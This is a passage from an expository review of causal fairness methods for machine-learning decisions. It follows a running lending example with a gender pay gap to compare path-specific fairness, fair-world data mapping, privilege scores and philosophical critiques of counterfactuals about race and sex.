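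*Fair Enough?* argues that a variable's relevance to the outcome is not a sufficient reason to keep group differences in it. If a decision-maker may use every variable that correlates with the outcome, however strongly group membership has shaped it, hardly anything counts as indirect discrimination. The definition of "justifiable fairness" in *CausalPre* (2025) can easily have this effect. It lets the user declare some attributes admissible, and any reasonable classifier then counts as fair if every path from the protected attribute to the outcome passes through one of them. The lender could therefore declare salary admissible and keep its old rule.

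Accepting only indirect effects does not prevent this, because an effect can be direct in one model and indirect in another. *SPARC* (2024) treats the direct path to the prediction as explicit discrimination and allows that other paths may carry legitimate information. The 5,000 by which employers underpay women in the same occupation is a direct effect of gender on salary, but it affects the loan decision only through salary. Under this approach, the lender could keep all 12,000.

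Even if the objections are right, part of the occupational difference may be fair. Chiappa and Isaac mention that a path may be only partly fair, and occupation is probably such a path, since both preference and exclusion can affect it. If just 1,000 of the 7,000 comes from exclusion, this applicant's comparison salary is 46,000 and the lender should approve the loan. In practice, nobody can separate the fair and unfair parts that precisely.

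### Who makes the choice

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) observes that path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which paths are admissible. The lender would then decide whether to keep a difference that it may profit from. Wachter and colleagues favour methods that force institutions to make such decisions openly, but an open decision can still be self-serving.

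In practice, developers often choose which group differences to keep. According to *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019), machine learning practitioners were the main designers of fairness measures, and researchers had no systematic way to include other people's judgements. The paper also calls for a way to overrule opinions that violate basic rights or reflect harmful stereotypes. This matters for occupational differences between men and women, which a majority might accept because they think some jobs are for men.

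Later projects have involved more people. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from a bank in Italy to design software for examining the fairness of loan decisions. The participants contributed knowledge of lending, but they all worked for the bank. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) proposes a questionnaire about stakeholders' beliefs, which includes business necessity as a possible justification, and demonstrates the questionnaire with invented answers.

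*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) asked 18 people to set their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating system. Most set more than one, and some of the criteria named features that the model should not use. The study concludes that people can do this with the right information and tools, though the process is long and demanding. Excluding a feature is also weaker than judging a path unfair, because occupation, if excluded, would still affect the decision through salary.

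No participants in these studies were asked to divide a causal effect like the 12,000 penalty into acceptable and unacceptable parts. To do so, they would need to understand the causal model, the doubts about it, and the moral question.

Zanna and colleagues propose separating the two tasks. Analysts would fill in a "Causal Card" that records the causal model, the important assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. Domain experts, auditors, lawyers and the people affected could then help judge which paths are permissible and what the institution should do. Zanna and colleagues illustrate the card with the census data but have not tested it in an organisation. A card for the applicant's case would have to record that her refusal depends on accepting the whole effect of sex on occupation, and that the lender would approve her loan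 if even a seventh of that effect were unfair.

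## Building a fair world for everyone

Path-specific methods require someone to decide which effects of a protected attribute to keep. Bothmann and colleagues would remove all of them for everyone at once. They define a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. Institutions would then base their decisions on an estimate of this world.

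In the salary example, the equation becomes X = 50 + U for everyone, so the applicant with a U of 2 earns 52,000 as a woman.

### Why the fair world should guide decisions

Bothmann and colleagues start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. People are never equal in every respect, so a society has to decide which differences matter for a given decision. For a loan, what matters might be the probability of repayment. A fair lender's decision then depends only on that probability, and a higher probability never leads to a worse decision for the applicant.

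If sex is a protected attribute, the relevant quantity becomes the probability of repayment in the fair world, because society takes responsibility for the effects of sex on pay instead of leaving individual women to bear them. Bothmann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to criminal justice, where racial profiling may raise the rate at which police re-arrest people from some ethnic groups.

Bothmann and colleagues think that removing only some causal paths does not satisfy many current laws, which forbid discrimination through any path. This claim is too strong for EU law, which allows a lender or employer to justify a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage. Bothmann and colleagues do accept that norms may change, and they call for path-specific methods.

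### How the fair world differs from counterfactual fairness

| Stage | Counterfactual fairness | Fair world |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the causal model | A changes for one person and the equations stay | A stays and the equations lose its effects |
| The applicant who earns 40,000 | A man who earns 52,000 | A woman who earns 52,000 |
| Another woman with the same U | Still earns 40,000 | Also earns 52,000 |
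| Training data | Observed records | Records adjusted to the fair world, including outcomes |
| New applicants | The model uses their observed information | The lender adjusts their information first |
| Test | Same prediction in the observed and counterfactual worlds | Accurate predictions in the fair world |

The training data can change the result. The counterfactually fair classifier trained on the lender's past decisions gives anyone with a U between −4 and 8 only a 50% chance of approval, because the lender refused the women in that range. In the fair world, these women would have earned at least 46,000, and the lender's old rule would have approved them too. A classifier trained on the adjusted records therefore gives everyone in the range a 100% chance.

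Predictions based on fair-world data are also counterfactually fair. The applicant and her male counterpart both earn 52,000 in that world, so they get the same decision. Bothmann and colleagues regard this as necessary but not sufficient. They also want each person's predicted probability to match the true one, which tossing a coin would not achieve. Since nobody can observe one person's true probability, they suggest checking predictions in every subgroup that a computer can identify and tolerating small errors.

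### Mapping records into the fair world

No records exist from the fair world, so a modeller has to construct them. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, do this by giving each woman the value of a man with the same rank. Nobody's sex changes, which they consider an advantage over methods that imagine a woman as a man. Their residual-based mapping works as follows for the applicant who earns 40,000.

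1. Predict salary separately for women and men. With no other information, the predictions are the group averages, 38,000 and 50,000.
2. Subtract the prediction from each person's actual salary. The applicant's remainder, or residual, is 2,000.
3. Find her rank among the women's residuals. Hers is higher than 55% of them.
4. Find the man's residual with the same rank. It is also 2,000, because residuals run evenly from −20,000 to 20,000 in both groups.
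5. Add this residual to the prediction for men: 50,000 + 2,000 = 52,000.

If men's salaries were more spread out, with residuals from −30,000 to 30,000, the man at her rank would have a residual of 3,000, and her mapped salary would be 53,000.

If age also affects pay, the first step predicts salary from age within each group. The third step still ranks each woman's residual among all women, not only those her age. This requires less data, but it assumes that salaries spread equally around the predicted salary at every age.

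The modeller repeats the procedure for every variable that sex affects, including the outcome. A woman's mapped repayment record reflects her mapped salary, so some recorded defaults can become repayments. Men's records stay as they are. When another woman applies, the lender maps her salary and savings and enters the mapped values into the model, but not her sex.

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, had already developed a similar method called fairadapt. It estimates whole distributions and follows the causal graph one variable at a time. Let x₁ be a woman's level of education and x₂ her salary. Her adapted education x̃₁ satisfies

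P(X₁ ≥ x₁ | A = 1) = P(X₁ ≥ x̃₁ | A = 0)

Her adapted salary x̃₂ then satisfies

P(X₂ ≥ x₂ | X₁ = x₁, A = 1) = P(X₂ ≥ x̃₂ | X₁ = x̃₁, A = 0)

A woman who is more educated than 60% of women gets the education of a man who is more educated than 60% of men. If she earns more than 30% of the women at her original level of education, she gets the salary of a man who earns more than 30% of the men at that new level. The modeller can also tell fairadapt to leave some variables, such as occupation, unchanged if their relationship with sex is acceptable.

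Ranks are ambiguous when a variable has only two values. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men have small savings. A woman with small savings has a two-thirds chance of keeping them and otherwise gets larger savings, so two women with identical records can end up with different savings by chance.

In the 2023 paper, Bothmann and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated credit data, for which they could write the equations of both worlds. Over 1,000 runs, the gap between men's and women's average predicted chance of being a good credit risk was 11.2 percentage points in the observed world. Both methods reduced the average gap to less than 0.2 points. When gender also affected age but the assumed causal graph omitted this effect, the gap fell only from 17.2 points to 3.6 with residual-based mapping and 5.6 with fairadapt. The comparison somewhat favours residual-based mapping, because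 its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that produced the data.

### Changes for the advantaged group

If the mapping is exact, women's new records have the same distribution as those of men the same age. A model trained on both groups then learns the relationship between salary and repayment that holds among men, and the lender applies it to everyone. This can change men's predictions too, even though their records stay the same.

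Bothmann and colleagues illustrate this with the COMPAS data on reoffending. They mapped non-white defendants' prior offences, charges and reoffending to the distributions for white defendants. In the model trained on the mapped data, the coefficient for each prior offence fell from 0.15 to 0.05. The mapping reduced a 63-year-old non-white man's prior offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83% to 30%. It left a 50-year-old white woman's 30 prior offences unchanged, but her predicted chance still fell from 94% to 53%.

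The average prediction fell by 9.2 percentage points for non-white defendants and by about half a percentage point for white defendants. But 24% of non-white defendants received a higher prediction than before, so removing a group's average disadvantage does not help every member of the group.

### Which world accuracy refers to

Requiring a model to be fair usually makes it less accurate. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, attribute this conflict to testing models on biased records. They simulated loan applications in an observed world and a fair world 25 times. They trained 11 models on the observed-world records, with an increasing penalty for any difference between the groups' average predictions. They then tested the models on observed data, on fair-world data, and on observed data mapped with fairadapt or the residual-based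 method.

They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. A stricter penalty lowered the AUC on the observed data but raised it on the fair-world data and both sets of mapped data. The penalty pushes the groups' predictions together, which improves accuracy when the groups' outcomes are the same.

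The same pattern appeared, with smaller changes, in 83,808 mortgage applications by Black and white borrowers in Wisconsin in 2022. Leininger and colleagues also trained models without any penalty and tested each on the same kind of data used to train it. A parity score of 1 in the table means both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate.

| Data for training and testing | Parity, simulation | AUC, simulation | Parity, Wisconsin | AUC, Wisconsin |
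|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.809 | 0.716 |
| Fair world | 0.987 | 0.897 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mapped with fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.712 |
| Mapped with residuals | 0.982 | 0.893 | 0.994 | 0.713 |

The models trained on mapped data also came close to equal error rates, and their positive predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. An imperfect classifier cannot normally achieve both unless the groups have the same rate of positive outcomes, as they do by construction in the fair world.

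Leininger and colleagues conclude that a lender no longer has to choose between fairness and accuracy. This is true if accuracy means agreement with fair-world outcomes. But borrowers repay or default in the observed world, and a high AUC in the fair world does not show how many will repay. The AUCs in the table also do not show which model is best, because the outcomes being predicted differ from row to row.

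### Privilege scores

The difference between the two worlds can also serve as a measure of advantage. *Privilege Scores* defines a person's score as

δ = π(x) − ψ(x_F)

Here π(x) is the probability of a good outcome given the person's features in the observed world, and ψ(x_F) is the corresponding probability in the fair world. A negative score means the person is worse off in the observed world.

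In a fictional example, a bank refuses Amina a mortgage because its model gives a 0.30 probability that she will repay. Her estimated probability in the fair world is 0.97. Her score is the difference, 0.30 − 0.97 = −0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to −0.55.

To divide the score among causal paths, the modeller first maps her features but keeps the model from the observed world. Two features depend on sex in this example: whether she has a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and whether she has a leadership role. Both are 0 for Amina. Mapping the degree to 0.6, which represents a higher probability of having chosen such a subject, raises her prediction by 0.25. Mapping leadership to 0.2 raises it by 0.12. Each figure is an average over the two orders in which the modeller could make the changes, since the effect of one may depend on the other.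 Her prediction is now 0.67, and switching to the model trained on fair-world data adds the last 0.30:

−0.67 = −0.25 (degree) − 0.12 (leadership) − 0.30 (difference between the models)

The last part has two components. The observed-world model's predictions are 0.10 higher on average across the population but 0.30 lower for someone with Amina's mapped features, so the disadvantage particular to people like her is 0.40.

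The bank might defend the 0.37 that comes from Amina's career as a valid reason to consider her a higher risk. The remaining 0.30 would support her complaint because it may come from direct discrimination, though it may also come from something the causal graph leaves out.

This uncertainty is large in the real mortgage data, which covers 14,758 applications in Louisiana in 2022. The outcome was whether the lender granted the loan. Non-white applicants in the test data had an average score of −0.249. The size of the loan accounted for −0.033 of this, its purpose for −0.024 and the applicant's debt-to-income ratio for −0.010. The difference between the models accounted for the other −0.183, nearly three quarters of the total. The graph does not include credit history, so this remainder can't show how much lenders discriminated directly.

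### Ranks within the group

Both mapping methods preserve women's order among themselves. Plečko and Meinshausen defend this as the smallest total change that makes the groups alike. They also find it hard to see how it could be fair for a very successful person to lose a high rank in the imagined world. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) adds a practical reason by proving that assuming ranks are preserved allows researchers to determine counterfactual outcomes from data.

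But discrimination can change the order of women's earnings. Suppose mothers lose 16,000 a year to discrimination and other women lose 8,000. A mother with a U of 4 earns 38,000, and a woman with no children and a U of −2 earns 40,000. Without discrimination, the mother would earn 54,000 and the other woman 48,000. A mapping that ranks all women together by their actual earnings still places the mother below the other woman.

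### The level chosen as the standard

A modeller can remove the effect of sex on earnings by raising women to the men's level, lowering men to the women's level or choosing a level in between. Bothmann and colleagues consider the resulting worlds equally valid ways to remove the effect. When they reversed the direction of the mapping in their simulation, individuals mostly kept their ranks, but the general level of the predictions changed. If the lender keeps its threshold of 46,000, such a change affects who gets a loan.

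| Standard | Salary in the fair world | Applicant with a U of 2 | Approved in each group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's level | 50 + U | 52, approved | 60 |
| Halfway between | 44 + U | 46, approved | 45 |
| Women's level | 38 + U | 40, refused | 30 |

All three worlds treat women and men alike, but under the women's standard the applicant is still refused, and so is a man with the same background factors, who would have got the loan in the observed world.

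Bothmann and colleagues recommend mapping the smaller group to the larger one, because more data give better estimates. Men make up 69% of their simulated applicants, so men's finances become the standard. If women outnumbered men in the dataset, the same advice would make women's finances the standard, and the lender in the example would approve half as many people. The relative size of the groups in a dataset is a poor basis for deciding what people should have.

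### Outcomes and other inequalities

The fair world also keeps the recorded outcome, which in the Wisconsin and Louisiana data is the lender's decision to grant a loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. The mapping gives Black or non-white applicants the approvals they would have had under the criteria applied to white applicants. If those criteria are too strict or have little to do with repayment, they remain so for everyone.

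Choosing a different quantity can also make the fair world a bad guide. Bothmann and colleagues normally use recorded quantities such as taxable income as they are, but suggest that a society could replace them with their fair-world values. Correcting the applicant's income, which helps her when she applies for a loan, would then make her pay tax on 52,000 while earning 40,000.

The fair world keeps inequality unrelated to the protected attribute. With men's pay as the standard, salaries still range from 30,000 to 70,000 because U still varies. If part of U comes from parents' wealth, that advantage remains unless society also protects family background. The modeller may also keep the effects of a legally protected attribute. Bothmann and colleagues keep the effect of age in their credit example, although the EU Charter forbids age discrimination. Leininger and colleagues remove the effects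 of race from the Wisconsin data but keep those of gender, which they acknowledge could also count as protected.

### Whether data can confirm the fair world

The simulations can compare mapped data with the fair world only because the researchers wrote the equations for both. With real data, samples from the imagined distribution are almost never available, as *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes for counterfactuals in general. Plečko and Meinshausen accept that nobody can test the assumption that ranks are preserved, even in principle. They prove that, if the causal graph is right, fairadapt produces equal distributions for the groups even when this assumption is false.

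That guarantee also limits what comparing groups can confirm. Leininger and colleagues judge a mapping successful if stricter fairness penalties raise the AUC on the mapped data, as they do in the true fair world. But suppose a modeller reversed the order of the women's salaries, as in the model where U has opposite effects on women and men, and assigned repayments at the rates found among men with the new salaries. The AUC would rise in the same way, even though almost every woman would have the wrong salary.

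Confidence intervals don't solve this problem either, because they measure the uncertainty from limited data and take the causal graph as given. In a simulation for *Privilege Scores*, the assumed graph lacked an arrow from gender to age. With residual-based mapping, the 90% intervals contained the true total score about 95% of the time, but contained the true value of the component that measures the average difference between the two models only 31% of the time. An auditor could therefore estimate the total reasonably well but be misled about how much each component contributed.

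A modeller can find some mapping errors by comparing two models. Since an exact mapping to the men's level gives women the same distribution as men, a model trained on the mapped data should closely match one trained on men's records alone. In the COMPAS example, a modeller could fit the same model to white defendants only and see whether the coefficient for prior offences is also about 0.05. A clear difference would mean the mapping is faulty, but a match would not show that each non-white defendant was assigned the right number of prior offences, or that white defendants' records are the right standard.

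## Whether group membership can change while society stays the same

Counterfactual fairness and the fair world both treat sex or race as a variable that a modeller can separate from the rest of society. Some legal scholars and philosophers object that this separation is impossible because being a woman or being Black consists partly of social relations, including how institutions and other people treat members of the group. If so, a modeller cannot change a person's group while holding all those relations fixed.

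### The objection to measuring the effect of race alone

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) criticises what she calls the counterfactual causal model of discrimination. On this model, an employer discriminates if it would have treated an applicant differently had only her race been different. A US court once described the central question in employment discrimination this way, and Pearl cites the decision to support his causal theory of discrimination (Phenomenal World, 2019).

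Her argument has five steps:

1. To measure the effect of race alone, a researcher must change a person's race and leave the person otherwise the same.
2. Race is not a biological trait. Slavery, colonisation, segregation and other practices created racial categories, which consist of social relations and meanings.
3. These relations shape people's medical care, schooling, housing and work from birth. They also shape how others interpret people's qualifications.
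4. A change of race that leaves all this untouched changes only the outward signs of race, such as skin colour or a name.
5. Disliking those signs alone would be like disliking freckles. It might be unkind or irrational, but it would not explain why the law treats racial discrimination as a distinct wrong.

Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination cannot mean the effect of race alone. She compares trying to isolate that effect to asking how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects a country. Nothing is left to compare once the two countries' histories, institutions and languages are removed.

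Her argument also applies to experiments. Suppose a researcher gives a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma. Because US cities have segregated and neglected Black schools, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. The researcher could name a mostly white school or add a test score, but the employer would also associate different things with these depending on the applicant's race.

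Kohler-Hausmann still accepts such experiments as evidence of discrimination. In her view, they are convincing because most people believe that applicants with these qualifications deserve the same response whatever their race. The experiment relies on this moral belief but does not test it.

She defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing part of a social category in a morally objectionable way. She deliberately leaves open what the categories consist of and which acts are objectionable, so her definition does not settle whether the lender discriminates when it judges women by their salaries.

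### Causes and constituent parts

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the objection to causal graphs. A causal relation connects two things that exist separately, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive relation concerns what makes something the thing it is. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms are parts of a water molecule, not causes of it. Removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

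Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that a modeller can change one equation without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this assumption on a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe in papal infallibility. Under modularity, a modeller could replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. They find this absurd because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. They likewise argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what being male or female means in our society.

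Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational, but not discrimination in the usual sense. It would become discrimination if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards other careers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann infer that a protected group must be more than a set of people who share a trait.

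The example explains well why the law protects sex and not earlobes, but it is weaker evidence that the disadvantage is part of what sex is. A defender of causal models can say that sex is a trait, and that the law protects it because it causes disadvantage in our society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that one Catholic can skip Mass without changing Catholicism. This makes their objection less damaging to counterfactual fairness than to the fair world. Counterfactual fairness turns one applicant into a man and leaves everyone else's pay alone, so "man" and "woman" keep their present meaning. The fair world removes the pay gap for everyone. If lower pay is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, removing it could also change which jobs people choose, how couples divide housework and how salary relates to repayment. The modeller has no data on these changes and normally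 assumes they do not happen.

Path-specific methods have a similar problem when they use a hypothetical world in which as many women as men apply to mathematics departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that admissions in such a world could show whether a university discriminates in ours.

How serious this is depends on the size of the change. A fall in the pay gap from 12,000 to 11,000 would hardly turn women into a different category, so the comparison with water exaggerates how much the category depends on each part. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann sketch an idea for diagrams that would show which practices make up a category and how its meaning would change if those practices changed, but they do not offer a method for deciding which features are constitutive.

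### Which theory of race a counterfactual needs

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider three theories of what race is and ask whether counterfactual fairness makes sense under each. If race does not exist, as racial sceptics believe, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct, its definition includes power relations between groups, and they doubt that anyone can vary it separately from the struggle against injustice. That leaves the theory that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They conclude that counterfactual methods "can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are".

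The biological theory of race is false on Kasirzadeh and Smart's account, but it does not contradict itself, so "incoherent" is too strong. The word better describes the position of someone who calls race a social construct and then models it as a detachable trait. Their case against combining social constructs with counterfactuals is brief. Proponents designed counterfactual fairness to combat discrimination, so the purpose of the constructivist theory does not obviously rule out using the method. In places, Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything but race the same, although it changes every descendant of race in the causal graph.

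Their practical advice doesn't depend on these points. Suppose a university rejects Nora, and someone wants to test whether it would have admitted her if she had not been Latina. They advise the test's designers to state what they think being Latina is, what representing it as a single variable leaves out, and whom they consulted about it.

### When one group's position depends on the other's

Even if sex is a separate variable, a model can assign some advantages to one woman but not to all women, because those advantages exist only when other people lack them.

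Suppose the lender has enough money for only 90 loans, the number it made in the past. If the auditor asks about one woman at a time, 30 of the women the lender refused would have got a loan as men. But if all 100 women had been men, 120 applicants would have earned at least 46,000, so the lender would have had to raise its threshold to 52,000. Only 15 of the 30 women would then have got a loan, and 15 men would have lost theirs.

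Causal models usually exclude such effects by assuming "no interference", meaning that changing one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption often fails in communities, where a change in one person's income can affect their neighbours.

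Tang and colleagues also use a mathematical model of a selective college that reserves a quota of its scarce places for an underrepresented minority. Applicants come from a rich and a poor region, and their academic preparation depends only on the region. The quota leaves fewer places for everyone else, including non-minority applicants from the poor region, who face the same obstacles as their minority neighbours. Tang and colleagues prove that these applicants must meet a stricter threshold than minority applicants from the rich region unless preparation differs enough between the regions. This outcome therefore becomes more likely as the regions become more equal. The model leaves out racial discrimination within regions and schools, which could be a reason for the quota.

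Unpaid work creates the same difficulty. Suppose each man in the salary example earns 6,000 more because his wife does the housework, and each woman earns 6,000 less because she does it. One woman with a U of 2 could take a man's position, with a wife at home, and earn 52,000. But not everyone can have a spouse who does all the housework. If couples shared the housework and this cancelled both the bonus and the penalty, everyone would earn 44 + U, and she would earn 46,000. Everyone could earn 50 + U only if someone else did the work, such as paid cleaners or public nurseries.

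If employers underpay women and keep the money, they could raise women's pay to the men's level without taking anything from men. One woman's complaint can succeed whether or not this is the case, because it requires only one man's position.

### Letting the other attributes change

Alvarez and Ruggieri accept Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of all-else-equal comparisons but not her rejection of causal models. Her argument starts from the premise that a counterfactual must leave the person otherwise the same, which they deny. In their tenure example, Clara's male counterpart has 18 papers instead of 12 because the model also changes the things her sex has influenced. They see no better framework for testing discrimination. They say that philosophers can argue about similarity case by case, but that this is impractical when a test needs many comparable people.

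This is a good reply to the charge that counterfactuals ignore how sex shapes a career, but not to the objection to modularity, because the model still represents sex as a separate variable with a fixed list of effects.

It also makes it harder to say what the woman and her counterpart have in common. If growing up as a girl shaped her ambitions and interests, the modeller should treat these as effects of sex and change them too. Each change leaves fewer background factors, U, connecting her to the counterfactual man, until they may share little more than the same rank within their own groups.

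### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Another reply is that nobody's race has to change, only what the decision-maker believes about it. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a version by the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, in which the treatment is the applicant's race as the decision-maker perceives it. Kusner and colleagues made a similar suggestion in defence of counterfactual fairness. An experimenter can easily change the name on an application, and everything that happened before the employer read it stays the same.

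The timing matters in practice. In a 2015 case against a North Carolina sheriff, a judge rejected an analysis of 20,059 traffic-stop forms, partly because it did not account for facts such as how drivers reacted to the police. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, an analyst should not adjust for those facts, because they arise after the officer has perceived the driver's ethnicity, and that perception may influence both the encounter and what the officer writes down.

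Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving race often includes perceiving other things. For example, researchers who study prosecutors often compare Black and white defendants with the same criminal record and socioeconomic status. If prosecutors' ideas about race include beliefs about wealth and crime, adjusting for these removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The assumption that they include no such beliefs is a psychological claim that needs evidence. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not consider tests of discrimination impossible, but they want researchers to state what they think race is and which treatment would be fair.

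Their criticism applies more to what a result means than to whether there is one. If an employer's answers change with the name, something about the name affects those answers, regardless of what race is. The bigger problem with this reply is that it gives up the adjusted comparison, because changing only the sex the lender perceives leaves the applicant's salary at 40,000.

### Changing one component

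The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", whose parts include a person's name, dialect and neighbourhood. On their account, a researcher can change one part and observe the effect without changing the whole category.

Kohler-Hausmann answers that the parts may not work independently. She discusses a related proposal to ask how much of the health gap between Black and white Americans would remain if both groups had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood wealth. She sees no reason to assume that race would affect health in the same way in such a different society.

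Her doubt is reasonable for a change on that scale. It is less convincing when an experimenter changes the neighbourhood on a few hundred applications, because the rest of society stays as it was. But such an experiment measures only the effect of the neighbourhood, and the results of a series of them need not add up to the effect of race.

### Keeping the attribute and changing earlier conditions

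In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich avoid changing the protected attribute. Loftus is one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness. The three researchers ask what would have had to be different for a woman to get another outcome as a woman, rather than what would have happened to her as a man. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation and change the pre-existing background factors.

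The method works as follows:

1. Decide which background factors a person could have had differently and how far they could vary. The protected attribute stays fixed.
2. Draw many alternative values for those factors and run them through the unchanged equations.
3. Keep the cases that lead to the outcome of interest, such as a job offer.
4. Compare the conditions in those cases between people or groups.

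The main example is an employer that hires everyone in the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. Qualification scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0, and anyone above 0 counts as qualified. Majority applicants are hired at any score, so the scores of those hired average 0, while the scores of hired minority applicants average about 0.8. The test detects this unequal standard without changing anyone's group.

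The modeller has to choose an opportunity set, S, which contains the changeable conditions that represent a person's opportunities. Groups have equal opportunity if

P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g′)

for every outcome y and every pair of groups g and g′. The asterisks mark counterfactual values. In the salary example, S could contain U, salary or both.

| Lender's rule | U of approved women | U of approved men | Salary of approved women | Salary of approved men |
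|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of at least 46 | 8 to 20 | −4 to 20 | 46 to 58 | 46 to 70 |
| U of at least −4 | −4 to 20 | −4 to 20 | 34 to 58 | 46 to 70 |
| Coin toss | −20 to 20 | −20 to 20 | 18 to 58 | 30 to 70 |

The old rule fails on either measure. The counterfactually fair rule and the coin toss pass if S contains only U but fail if it includes salary, because approved women still earn less than approved men.

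Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in the law school data. They tested four predictors on 5,000 students with a version of the criterion that compares individuals with a wider group. The counterfactually fair predictor and a random one both passed when S contained only the background factors behind grades and entrance exam scores. All four predictors failed when S also included the exam score.

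Bynum and colleagues also simulated hiring with two age groups and two qualifications. When both qualifications were equally common in the two groups, every model that ignored age and age-related circumstances passed. When age-related circumstances also affected one qualification, every model failed whenever that qualification was in S. They conclude that fairness would then require changing the process that produced the imbalance.

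The method answers the objection that nobody can switch a person's race, and it does not need modularity. But it changes no equations, so it keeps the existing structure even more completely than counterfactual fairness does. It can show that no decision rule would be enough, but not what would happen if society changed. Someone also has to decide whether salary belongs in S, which amounts to deciding whether the pay gap is acceptable.

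### Measuring the conditions instead of the group

Tang, Kasirzadeh and colleagues want researchers to measure structural injustice through social determinants. These are conditions of a place or institution that social forces shape and many people share, such as school funding or pollution. A person's race is not a social determinant, and neither is a postcode. Tang and colleagues point out that a postcode is only a label, which nobody can improve, although a government can improve the schools within it.

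Asking "What if her school had received more money?" avoids the problem of changing a person's race, because it describes something that could actually happen. Tang and colleagues argue that an arrow from race to education is a poor substitute, because changing race in the model is not the same as changing the schools.

California census data show that people of the same race and sex can live in very different conditions. African American women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. This gap does not show how much the areas themselves affect income. The deprivation index ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage, so people in more deprived areas will tend to earn less, and people with low incomes may also move to cheaper areas.

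Tang and colleagues' second dataset covers about 45,000 patients of a US healthcare system. White women in poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later on average than those in richer areas, although the same guideline applied to both. The researchers simulated 10,000 screenings in the poorer areas, of which 1,367 led to early detection with the existing ages at first screening and 1,461 with the ages from the richer areas. They do not claim that the simulation identifies what causes the delay.

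The proposal is also a form of measurement, since Tang and colleagues say that audits should come before attempts to correct injustice. It usefully measures things a government or hospital could change, such as transport to a clinic. It is less useful for the lender's applicant. Women and men often share a home and a neighbourhood, so a comparison of areas could miss most of the 12,000 pay gap. It would also miss an employer who treats two neighbours differently because of their names.

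## What counterfactually fair decisions change in practice

A lender that adopts a counterfactually fair rule makes different decisions about real people, even if the idea of a counterfactual man is doubtful. If it replaces its salary threshold with the rule that requires a U of at least −4, it approves 60 out of 100 women instead of 30 and still approves 60 out of 100 men, although employers still pay women 12,000 less.

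Women and men now have the same approval rate, as demographic parity requires. Researchers disagree about how general this result is, and about whether a lender could equalise the rates without the causal model.

### Why the approval rates become equal

De Lara and colleagues derived this equality from the match between women's counterfactual characteristics and men's actual ones. The proof for the salary example can also start from the decisions themselves, again assuming that U has the same distribution among women and men:

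P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ(1, U) = 1 | A = 1)
= P(Ŷ(0, U) = 1 | A = 1)
= P(Ŷ(0, U) = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The second line is the rate at which the lender would approve the women if they were men. It equals the first line because the rule is counterfactually fair, and it equals the third line because U has the same distribution in both groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, prove this for predictions in general. Silva accepts this half of their argument but limits it to particular causal structures. If women apply only when their U is above 0, for example, the rule based on U approves every woman who applies but only 60% of the men. Path-specific versions can also leave a gap in approval rates, for example when the lender accepts the effect of sex on occupation.

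### Whether equal rates are enough

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that a trivial change makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Their proof uses the prediction itself as the estimate of a person's background factors, then repeats it as the final prediction. The prediction has the same distribution in every group, and changing someone's sex in the model does not alter it, so it meets the definition of counterfactual fairness. They can do this because they start with a predictor and choose the causal model afterwards.

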